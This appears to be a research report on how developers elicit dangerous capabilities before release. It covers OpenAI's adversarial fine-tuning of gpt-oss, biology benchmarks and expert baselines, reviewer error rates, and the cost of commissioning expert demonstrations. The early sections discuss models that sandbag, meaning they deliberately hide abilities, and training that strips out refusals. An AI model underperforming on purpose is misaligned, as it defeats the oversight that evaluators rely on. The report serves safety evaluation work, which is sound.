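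The estimate was that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The team calls this calculation naive. It treats all the challenges as equally hard, and some may be beyond the model however often it tries. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, but each attempt on a live system would risk detection.

### The supervised trial used another model's work

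The team also tried SFT and two changes to the way the model chooses its answers. SFT brought no improvement, and neither of the other two methods added more than four percentage points. Someone skimming these results might mistakenly conclude that OpenAI had tested training on worked solutions and found it useless.

The solutions came from an internal model, a precursor of o3, rather than from people. This model attempted the high-school and unsorted challenges, and the team trained gpt-oss to reproduce its successful attempts. In a second version, gpt-oss first rephrased each message in its own words to reduce the mismatch between the two models' styles. Similar rewriting worked for Mendes and colleagues in mathematics, but it made no difference here.

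The trial provides little evidence about expert demonstrations, for three reasons. First, the teacher was probably not much better than the student, since even the finished o3 was only slightly ahead of gpt-oss on the professional challenges. In the password experiments, demonstrations by a weak model often limited the trained model's performance. Second, the selection removed every problem the teacher couldn't solve, and those are the problems on which an expert would be most useful. Third, gpt-oss had already learned to solve problems step by step through extensive RL, so successful attempts at high-school challenges probably contained little that was new to it.

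Zhuo and colleagues got a clear improvement from model-written trajectories, but their models often got stuck in loops and had more basic habits left to learn. The contrast suggests that imitation helps most before a developer has trained a model heavily as an agent. It doesn't show whether a professional's trajectories would help after that training.

OpenAI could have run a fairer test on the cyber ranges. It had at least partial solutions, because in one test condition it gave the model part of the code that solves the scenario. It used this code to help the model during the test, not for training. The team expected that a security professional could solve every range, so professionals could presumably have written full solutions to similar ones.

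Wallace and colleagues write that collecting data for the most advanced capabilities "requires careful curation by domain experts", and acknowledge that their own dataset was still relatively small and covered the skills incompletely. In security, for example, they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no example of a real, previously unknown software flaw. They list their data first among the reasons they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do.

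### Why OpenAI chose reinforcement learning

A year before this study, Clymer and colleagues called SFT the gold standard for showing that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI instead built its campaign around RL and gave SFT one short trial. In the model card, OpenAI calls RL the "most apt technical approach" and says that its RL system adds new capabilities while preserving how a model reasons.

The second part of that explanation reflects how models had changed. gpt-oss is a reasoning model, and training it to imitate someone else's solutions could disrupt its reasoning. More RL of the same kind carries less risk of this because the model keeps learning from its own text. Such damage was a smaller consideration in the 2024 case for SFT, which rested mainly on the danger of a model hiding its abilities.

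RL also suited the material OpenAI had. Flags, answer keys and inserted errors all allow automatic grading, so the team could use thousands of tasks for which nobody had written a solution. Expert-written solutions would have taken far more time and money, though OpenAI doesn't mention this as a reason. The kind of attacker it imagined would face the same choice and might well use RL too.

The 2024 objection that RL can only reinforce what the model happens to try still applies. OpenAI had less reason to worry about deliberate sandbagging, since it was asking what attackers could do with the model, but a model that tries its best can also fail to find a solution. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves a certain kind of task once in a thousand attempts and makes 16 attempts at each task during training. It would succeed at least once on fewer than 2% of the tasks, leaving RL almost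 nothing to reinforce. If training on a few expert solutions raised its success rate to one in twenty, it would succeed at least once on 56% of the tasks, and RL could then improve it further.

Both methods seemed worth using for the cyber ranges, because every model scored zero on them without help. But OpenAI used the ranges only for testing and didn't train on anything comparable.

Evaluators still usually use SFT to recover abilities that a model hides. They have moved to RL most clearly where a program can check the answers and nobody suspects the model of holding back. A program can check answers about troubleshooting an experiment only if somebody has already turned the problem into a question with a known answer.

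### What other developers disclose

Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The paper predates two large American releases in late 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo.

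Meta left such tests out for an earlier model, Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight model for programming with 32 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the evaluators put some effort into elicitation by trying different instructions, allowing very long answers and giving the model ten attempts at each hacking challenge. They did no malicious fine-tuning because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta says it intends to explore this in future evaluations.

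The omission may have affected the results. Meta notes that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without carrying out the steps, possibly because of safety training. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges. The released version of gpt-oss-120b, which also sometimes gave general answers, solved 11.

Meta's assumption about the attacker is open to question too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one capable person can modify a model and pass it on to many users, who only have to download it. The Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. They also note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. That makes Meta's assumption more reasonable for a very large model than for one with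 32 billion parameters.

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave it extra safety training because users can modify open-weight models, and said it had passed release criteria based on the company's own scaling framework. Mint doesn't report whether meeting those criteria involved fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo's licence lets users fine-tune, modify and redistribute it within Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Testing only the unmodified model would miss what users can do under those terms.

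OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that other open models were already nearly as capable in biology. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this compares the model with a baseline that keeps moving. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. If every developer compares its model only with the last release, each step can look small while the total risk grows. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

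OpenAI discloses that it has trained versions of several recent closed models, including ChatGPT agent, not to refuse. The malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini went further, apparently as a trial run for gpt-oss.

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for training data would hold an attacker back much. They note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If expert solutions make a large difference, an attacker without experts will fall well short of the worst case, but one who can recruit a few virologists may exceed anything OpenAI measured. OpenAI could have tested how much expert solutions matter by training two copies of gpt-oss on the same protocol problems and including biologists' worked solutions for only one.

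## Laboratory protocols written to order, and how much their authors differ

No set of expert demonstrations in biology seems to be public, so the closest record of what they would involve comes from tests. Developers and non-profits have recruited hundreds of scientists to write laboratory protocols and questions for these tests, and some have reported how many they received, how many they kept and how other scientists scored on them.

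These figures are an imperfect guide to what would happen if an evaluator commissioned demonstrations. A demonstration must include the reasoning as well as the problem and the answer, so it takes longer to write and leaves more room for mistakes. But test designers also reject questions because anyone could answer them with a web search, and a training example doesn't need to be rejected for that reason.

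### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI turned the protocols it commissioned for its gpt-oss study into a test called TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues asked scientists with PhDs to write step-by-step protocols they had personally used in the laboratory, listing all equipment and reagents. The protocols could not be available online, and if a publication had inspired one, the author had to have changed several steps significantly. For each protocol, the author also wrote three short-answer questions, each introducing a mistake in one step and describing the result.

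In a made-up example, a plant scientist's protocol for extracting DNA from leaves says to grind the frozen leaf to a dry powder before it thaws. In the question, the leaf turned into a green paste during grinding, and the DNA came out in short fragments. The answer is that the leaf thawed, which let its own enzymes cut up the DNA. A published version of the protocol might say only "grind the tissue".

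OpenAI wanted unpublished, hands-on detail partly to avoid contamination. The older test ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which a model may have read in training, and OpenAI had to block websites such as protocols.io when it gave models a browser for that test. Much laboratory skill also never gets into papers. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and OpenAI wanted the questions to focus on physical steps that depend on it, such as how to break up a tissue sample.

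Such detail in a demonstration might also teach the model something it hasn't already read. But writing captures only part of a hands-on skill. The plant scientist can write "dry powder", for example, but a beginner may not know how dry the powder should be.

It is also unclear how much tacit knowledge matters. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic protocols in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. But a pilot with eight people doing basic tasks is very weak evidence about difficult virology.

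The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols to OpenAI, and the team kept 52 after experts had checked each other's work. Wallace and colleagues don't break down the reasons for rejection, so some of the other protocols may have been correct but unclear or unsuitable for a test.

Twelve other scientists then set the expert baseline by answering one question on each of the 52 protocols. All had a PhD in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and at least a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the third-best score in a group of twelve. The absence of one strong participant could therefore have moved the threshold noticeably.

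The baseline experts' work was in one way closer to a demonstration than the authors' work, because the experts had to reason from the bad result back to the cause, while an author who plants a mistake knows the cause from the start. An evaluator could ask such experts to write down their reasoning on problems separate from the test, and keep the attempts that reach the right answer.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

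The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the most widely used test of practical virology, came from a larger group of authors. Its questions are about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the non-profit SecureBio recruited authors by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology, where recruiting in person worked well because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. SecureBio required at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the authors averaged almost six years.

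Sixty-eight authors wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, or at most 64% of the submissions. By November 2026 the full test had 279, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

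Of the original 322 questions, 221 include an image, such as a photograph of cells. Virologists make many of their decisions based on what they see, so text-only demonstrations would leave out much of what they do. SecureBio also excluded a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous, and anyone commissioning demonstrations would have to decide whether to do the same.

To set the baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

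Strict marking helps explain the low score. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A virologist who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23). Guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time.

The rule against asking colleagues also makes the experts look less capable than they are at work. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls regularly showing pictures of cells to other researchers during a PhD and asking for advice. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at finding the answer that several experts would agree on.

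The baseline is better evidence about reviewers, who have to judge an unfamiliar experiment from its description, than about virologists who write demonstrations. A demonstration's author can choose a problem they have already solved, knows how the experiment ended, and can take more than half an hour, so the baseline doesn't imply that 78% of virologists' demonstrations would contain errors.

OpenAI has since commissioned a larger test. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience wrote its 750 tasks, about four each, and that 453 other experts reviewed them. The tasks come with 19,020 grading criteria, about 25 per task. OpenAI evidently recruited hundreds of biologists for one project, though the tasks cover biology in general, not only virology.

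### Little to go on in chemistry

There seems to be no public chemistry equivalent of TroubleshootingBench or the VCT, which would need practical problems written by working chemists and a reported score for other chemists. OpenAI has internal multiple-choice questions on naming organic molecules and predicting reactions, and it used some of them to train gpt-oss. These questions have short, definite answers and test little of the judgement needed to work out why a reaction gave less product than expected.

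Anthropic did not run its own chemical-risk tests when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 or Opus 4.5 later that year. In April 2026, it had two specialists in chemical defence question Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5, in June, it added an exercise in which PhDs without the relevant expertise wrote plans with the model's help, with an internet-only group for comparison. These exercises produced opinions of the model and written plans, but no sets of problems that other chemists had answered. An evaluator planning chemistry demonstrations therefore has no published acceptance rate or comparable expert baseline to use.

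### Long protocols written to a deadline

A demonstration for a dangerous-capability evaluation might have to cover a procedure with dozens of steps, whereas test questions are short. The best evidence on how well people write such documents comes from uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

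That trial appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic describes as novices, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Two contractor companies, Sepal AI and Mercor, supplied the participants. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Scores averaged 25% ± 13% for the internet-only group, 42% ± 11% for people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for people with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one mistake that would make the plan fail.

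Later trials used biologists with PhDs and a narrower task, writing a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The rubric for the 2026 trial had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants had 16 hours of working time spread over several days.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
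|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Anthropic's report on that model. Its later report on Mythos Preview gives 5.6 for the same trial.

Six more biologists took part in the 2026 trial using only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those written with Mythos Preview. In total, 28 biologists had up to 448 hours between them, and none produced a complete protocol. The best two protocols contained two critical failures each, and all the others had at least four.

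Time seems to matter as well as expertise. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the model-assisted group scored 67%, which Anthropic reports as 1.97 times the internet-only group's score, putting the latter at about 34%. The same calculation gives about 27% for the internet-only group in an earlier trial, which lasted two days instead of four. Different people took part, but Anthropic also attributes the higher score to the extra time.

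An evaluator should expect commissioned demonstrations to be better than these, because Anthropic chose biologists with no experience in biological weapons or defence and asked them for a protocol outside their speciality. OpenAI's rule that authors write up only what they have done themselves would avoid much of the problem. But it also limits the evaluator to procedures that an available author has carried out, which excludes many of the tasks that dangerous-capability tests are meant to cover.

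Anthropic compared specialists with other biologists directly in two exercises on a harmless counterpart task. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using AI models and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered plant disease. In June 2026, using Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic reports that in September, using Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams did slightly better than the three others. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

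With five or six teams, a single good or bad one could decide such comparisons. Still, the results suggest that a strong model hides much of the difference in expertise between authors. Specialists did notice things that the model had missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Such observations are the most valuable part of a demonstration, but they could easily get lost in a long document that the model mostly wrote.

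An evaluator who pays for human reasoning therefore has to make sure that people wrote it. In the September exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, so a ban on AI might mean fewer willing authors or much longer deadlines. Zhang and colleagues banned AI for half of their tests, told people how to avoid AI summaries in web searches, and logged all model use on their platform. They still could not rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere.

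### How far experts differ

An average score doesn't show how much depends on which expert the evaluator hires. In SecureBio's ranking of several older models among its virologists, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the whole test, did better than 81% of the experts, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8%, did better than 94%. Since the experts averaged 22.1%, a minority of them must have done far better than the rest. The rankings use only the questions that each expert answered, so they don't translate exactly into expert scores. Part of the spread is luck, because no expert answered the whole test.

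The choice of statistic can change a baseline as much as the choice of people can. The published figures use at least three kinds.

| Test | Expert baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Average, in each expert's own speciality |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | Experts' mean score |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | Experts' mean score |
| BioLP-bench, on errors in protocols | 38% | Average |
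| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | Average |
| ProtocolQA, short written answers | 54% | 80th percentile |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test | 80% | The experts' most common answer |

The figures for the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for BioLP-bench and multiple-choice ProtocolQA come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). On ProtocolQA, average experts scored 79% when they could choose from a list, while even a strong expert scored only 54% when they had to write the answer. Different people took the two versions, but a gap that large probably comes mainly from having options to choose from. An expert writing a demonstration has no such options, so the lower figure is the better guide to how often they would find the right cause unaided.

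For the last row, OpenAI took the answer that most experts chose on each question and counted how often it was right. A consensus is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. With five experts, this rises to 84%. A consensus baseline of 80% is therefore compatible with much lower individual scores, and the work of one expert writing alone should be closer to those individual scores.

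Experts also disagree when they judge the same model or plan. Three chemistry specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it a 0. Each had worked on their own scenario, so the model may really have been less useful to the third. For the June crop exercise, expert graders' estimates of how long the teams' plans would have taken without AI ranged from 40 to 95 working days, though some plans may have involved more work than others.

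No one seems to have published formal statistics on how often graders agree. Having two graders mark the same plans separately would show how much scores depend on the grader. Evaluators would need the same information about anyone they hired to review demonstrations.

### How current models compare

The best models now score well above the expert baselines on most of the tests with published comparisons. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the VCT. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT with images, over two and a half times the expert average. On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, Opus 4.5 scored 91% in 2025, compared with 79% for the average expert.

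Small differences between models mean little on these tests. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Such changes are much too small to explain the gap between models and experts.

A model can also make up for a user's lack of training. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to people with no background in science, who scored 5% with only the internet and 28% with AI models, more than the virologists scored. With AI models, these novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 33% and novices 25%. On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than with a novice's help.

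The protocol trials, which involved longer work, had similar results. Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the better half of the biologists who used it, and biologists with only the internet did worse than those who used it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Claude Fable 5, a later model, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

This makes demonstrations by ordinary experts less promising for evaluators than they were in 2024. If the model already troubleshoots better than most virologists, training it to imitate an average one could hold its score down, as weak demonstrations did in the password experiments. Meeting Clymer's condition that people can match the model's own actions would then require unusually good experts, more time, or several experts working together.

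Experts are still better than the models at some things that these tests barely measure. Specialists who questioned Mythos Preview found that it preferred complicated designs to simple ones that would work, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and rarely challenged a user's mistaken assumptions. Mythos 5.1 still gave overly optimistic initial plans and revised them readily once an expert objected. A demonstration in which an expert rejects an attractive plan and explains the reasons might help more than another correct answer to a troubleshooting question.

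### Why a protocol is expensive to check

A protocol has no flag to confirm that it is correct, as a capture-the-flag challenge does, so the surest check is to carry it out. To check the plant scientist's protocol, somebody would have to order the materials, grind the leaves, extract the DNA and run it on a gel. A simple extraction would take perhaps a day, but many procedures with viruses or cell cultures would take weeks. An evaluator usually can't have dangerous procedures carried out at all.

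A laboratory run is also less conclusive than a flag. An experiment can fail because the protocol is wrong, or because the person made a mistake or used an old reagent. It can also succeed even though the protocol contains an unnecessary step or a wrong explanation. Anthropic warns that there would be a large gap between writing a protocol that earns full marks on its rubric and carrying that protocol out.

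Planting an error solves part of this problem because the author then knows the answer. But another fault might explain the same result. In the leaf example, short fragments of DNA could also come from shaking the tube too hard later. A reviewer has to decide whether the description rules that out, and an answer that mentions both possibilities may be more careful than the one in the answer key.

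Rubrics make grading more consistent, but answers earn marks only for what the rubric's authors thought of. Mythos 5 scored 77% on a long virology task, while the older Opus 4.7 scored 82%. Anthropic found that the newer model often left out small steps that earn marks under the rubric, and did not consider the difference a real loss of ability. An experienced virologist who left out steps that every colleague knows would lose marks in the same way.

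Automatic grading can be even worse. Anthropic plans to retire a test of DNA design partly because the test's automatic scorer may reject approaches that could work and accept designs that would not. Expert answer keys are not fully reliable either. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key, and asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a dependable standard.

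Records of real experiments might offer a cheaper check, since the outcomes are already known. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes a test that Benchling, a laboratory software company, built from thousands of such records. These records could serve the same purpose as writeups in security, though they might not explain why an experiment failed.

In most cases, then, an evaluator has to rely on other experts to review the work. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, and one suspected that this was partly because people miss errors outside their own field. A virologist reviewing a protocol from a neighbouring speciality could miss errors too.

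### How many flaws survive review

A simple calculation shows how much review can achieve. Let f be the share of submitted demonstrations with a serious flaw, q the chance that one reviewer catches such a flaw, and k the number of reviewers per demonstration. The evaluator discards a demonstration if any reviewer finds a flaw.

A flawed demonstration gets through only if every reviewer misses the flaw, which has probability (1−q)^k. The flawed demonstrations that survive therefore make up f(1−q)^k of the original submissions. All the sound ones survive as well, and they make up 1−f. Dividing the surviving flawed part by everything that survives gives

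flawed share after review = f(1−q)^k / (1 − f + f(1−q)^k)

Suppose 40 of 100 demonstrations are flawed and each reviewer catches half the flaws. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published either figure for laboratory protocols.

| Reviewers | Sound ones kept | Flawed ones kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 14% |
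| 3 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| 4 | 60 | 2.5 | 4% |

With two reviewers, about one in seven of the remaining demonstrations is still flawed. Each further reviewer costs about the same as the last but removes fewer flawed demonstrations. Some of the remaining flaws matter less than others, and the experiments in mathematics suggest that a slip in otherwise good reasoning does little harm.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, that reviewers work independently and are equally good, and that they never reject a sound demonstration. The first two assumptions are probably too optimistic. Reviewers with similar training may miss the same flaws. If no available reviewer would notice 10 of the 40 flaws, at least 10 of the remaining 70 demonstrations (14%) will be flawed, however many people read them.

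Reviewers also reject good work. If each of two reviewers wrongly rejects a fifth of the sound demonstrations, only about 38 of the 60 remain, alongside the same 10 flawed ones, and the flawed share rises to 21%. Such rejections could easily happen where experts disagree about the best method.

Repairing demonstrations is better than discarding them if the repairs are correct. SecureBio's reviewers edited questions as well as judging them. If two reviewers fix every flaw they find, the evaluator keeps all 100 demonstrations and only 10% are flawed. But repairing a flaw takes more skill and time than noticing it, because the reviewer has to know the right answer.

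An acceptance rate alone doesn't show how good the accepted material is. Suppose an evaluator accepts 52 of 100 submissions, about the rate for TroubleshootingBench, and reviewers reject no sound ones. If the reviewers caught every flawed submission, 48 were flawed and all of them were removed. But if two reviewers each independently caught only half of the flawed submissions, 64 were flawed and 16 of the 52 accepted ones (31%) still are.

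An evaluator can tell these cases apart by measuring how good the reviewers are at finding errors. One way is to plant errors in protocols known to work and count how many each reviewer finds. Another is to have two reviewers read all the demonstrations separately and compare their lists of flawed ones. If each lists 20 and 10 are on both lists, each reviewer has caught half of what the other found, so the total number of flawed demonstrations is probably around 40 (20 × 20 / 10). This estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

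## Pay, supply and how many demonstrations can be had

Nobody seems to publish prices for expert demonstrations. The closest evidence is what companies offer specialists for similar work, and much of it comes from Mercor, which recruits experts to write and check training material for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The figures below are advertised rates, so people may earn more or less, and none is a price per demonstration.

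### What companies offer

Pay for biologists depends on the task. Around June 2026, Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* advert offered $65 to $70 an hour for AI safety work, writing prompts and judging a model's answers. An earlier advert with the same title, from March 2026, offered $80 to $90 for writing, solving and reviewing difficult problems. Mercor's *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)*, from around August 2025, offered $100 plus bonuses for writing detailed protocols.

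The protocol work sounds most like writing demonstrations, but it was for a study of how much AI helps biologists, and Mercor excluded anyone with significant virology experience, so the rate doesn't show what a virologist would want for the same work. Mercor offered $105 for *Virologist* in spring 2026, but that job was open to PhDs in several areas of biology and involved checking AI-generated text and writing grading rubrics. For *Biology Research Expert (PhD)*, which covered fields such as genomics, Mercor offered only $50 to $70. That work was closer to writing demonstrations, as Mercor wanted material that shows how experts reason through complex biological data.

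Chemists get similar offers. Mercor's *Chemistry Expert (PhD)* listing offered $65 to $70, the same as for biologists' safety work. Early in 2026, its *Research Chemist* listing offered $60 to $80 for olympiad-style problems with full solutions and reasoning. These have the form of demonstrations, but they cover harmless textbook chemistry. Mercor's *Chemistry PhD* listing had the highest chemistry rate, $90 to $130 for a "scientific domain expert".

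Leading hackers cost far more. Around August 2026, Mercor's *Cybersecurity Research Expert* listing offered $200 to $250 an hour to people such as members of top CTF teams and those who had found flaws in widely used software. The job was to evaluate AI-generated security analyses, not to write solutions. Ordinary penetration testers probably cost less. Mercor has since closed its *Cybersecurity Expert (OSCP Required)* listing, which asked for a common penetration-testing certificate. It now sends applicants to a general software pool that includes security engineering, where rates have ranged from $70 to $150.

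One advert, Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026), offered $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task in July. The tasks were reviewing AI outputs, labelling data and inventing realistic scenarios, so the price is a poor guide to what a worked solution to a hacking problem would cost.

Rates also vary between recruiters. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median for red-teaming and AI safety work open to US residents at $90 an hour, with company medians from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. Lawyers can earn more than scientists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* gives $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics.

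Developers pay their own safety staff more than they offer most of these contractors. According to Axios' *Help wanted*, OpenAI advertised a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, and Anthropic offered salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s for analysts of dangers such as explosives and nuclear weapons. Over a year of 40-hour weeks, OpenAI's range comes to about $140 to $215 an hour before benefits. Spectrum Labs' *GenAI CBRN Expert* (2026) offered less, $146,000 to $155,000 (about $70 to $75 an hour), for testing AI systems on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. But a virologist good enough to correct a leading model could probably get a staff job, and might not write protocols for $100 an hour.

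Evaluators also pay more than the advertised rate. *Mercor*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts contractors' share at 60–70% of what customers pay. If that holds for a particular project, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the customer $143 to $167 an hour.

### The cost of one accepted demonstration

An evaluator pays for every submission, including those that reviewers reject. The cost of each accepted demonstration is therefore

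cost = (w·h + k·w·v) / a

w is the hourly pay, h the hours needed to write one demonstration, k the number of reviewers, v the hours each review takes, and a the acceptance rate. The first term is the cost of writing and the second is the cost of reviewing. Dividing by a spreads the cost of rejected work over the accepted work.

Suppose experts earn $100 an hour and take 16 hours per demonstration, two reviewers spend three hours each, and half the submissions pass. Writing then costs $1,600 and reviewing $600, so each submission costs $2,200 and each accepted demonstration $4,400. A hundred accepted demonstrations cost $440,000. The recruiter's share would raise this to about $630,000 to $730,000.

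The table shows how the result changes with the task. All the inputs are assumptions. The acceptance rate of one half is close to that of TroubleshootingBench, for which OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols, but those were test material rather than demonstrations.

| Assumed task | Pay per hour | Writing | Reviews | Accepted | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long biology protocol | $100 | 16 hours | 2 × 3 hours | 50% | $4,400 |
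| Short biology problem, careful review | $100 | 4 hours | 2 × 3 hours | 50% | $2,000 |
| Short biology problem, quick review | $100 | 4 hours | 2 × 1 hour | 50% | $1,200 |
| Long hacking challenge with a flag | $225 | 16 hours | 1 × 1 hour | 80% | $4,800 |

If writing takes a quarter as long but reviewing takes the same time as before, the cost falls by only a little more than half, because reviewing then costs more than writing. Short solutions are usually quicker to check, but a reviewer may need two hours to understand an unfamiliar experiment before reading a page about it. In the hacking example, checking solutions by their flags saves enough on reviewing and rejected work to make up for most of the difference in pay.

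Sixteen hours may be too little time to write a long protocol. Anthropic gave 28 biologists that long in its 2026 trial, and none produced a complete protocol, though they were working outside their speciality. Doubling the writing time to 32 hours raises the cost to $7,600.

A low acceptance rate raises the cost of each accepted demonstration, and repairing rejected work can lower it. Suppose an expert spends four more hours on each rejected protocol and all the repairs succeed. The average cost per submission rises from $2,200 to $2,400, but the cost per accepted demonstration falls from $4,400 to $2,400. If a fifth of the repairs fail, the cost per accepted demonstration is still only about $2,700.

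Extra reviewing quickly becomes a worse use of money. In the earlier made-up example with 100 submissions, 70 demonstrations remained after two reviews, ten of them flawed. A third reviewer spending three hours on each of the 70 would cost $21,000 and catch about five of the flawed ones, or $4,200 per flawed demonstration caught. The evaluator could commission and review nearly two more submissions for that amount.

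The formula leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing the writers, designing the tasks and storing the results safely. Even so, a large developer could afford several hundred demonstrations. Wallace and colleagues assumed their attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing alone. A small institute would find it much harder to justify spending $2.2 million on 500 long protocols.

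### How many experts can write in two weeks

Time may be a tighter limit than money. The number of accepted demonstrations is

N = a·E·H·T / h

where E is the number of experts, H the hours each works per week, T the number of weeks, and a and h are as before.

OpenAI limited any work proposed by outside reviewers of its gpt-oss tests to 14 business days, or 2.8 weeks. Suppose twelve experts are ready on the first day and each works 15 hours a week, the low end of the range in Mercor's adverts for AI safety work. Together they have 504 hours, enough for 31 demonstrations that each take 16 hours to write. If half pass review, the evaluator gets about 15.

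This estimate is optimistic because each expert's 42 hours run out ten hours into a third demonstration. If nobody can take over the unfinished demonstrations, only 24 are completed and about 12 pass.

The estimate also depends on having separate reviewers. Reviewing each of the 31 demonstrations twice, at three hours per review, would take 186 hours and require five more experts on the same schedule. These reviewers would have little to do in the first week and too much on the last day, when many of the demonstrations arrive. If the twelve writers reviewed each other's work instead, each submission would take 22 hours of their combined time, and only about 11 submissions would pass.

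If each task took four hours, the same twelve writers could complete 126 demonstrations, of which 63 would pass. But if each review took three hours, the evaluator would need 18 reviewers. Someone planning a large set of short demonstrations should probably recruit the reviewers first.

In the password experiments, a handful of good examples often unlocked a hidden ability, so 15 could be plenty for that purpose, though that is far fewer than the 486 trajectories that improved models at CTF challenges. Twelve experts would need about 36 weeks to produce 200 accepted long protocols. Sixty experts could do it in about seven weeks for the same total pay, but sixty people with the right laboratory experience may not exist or be available.

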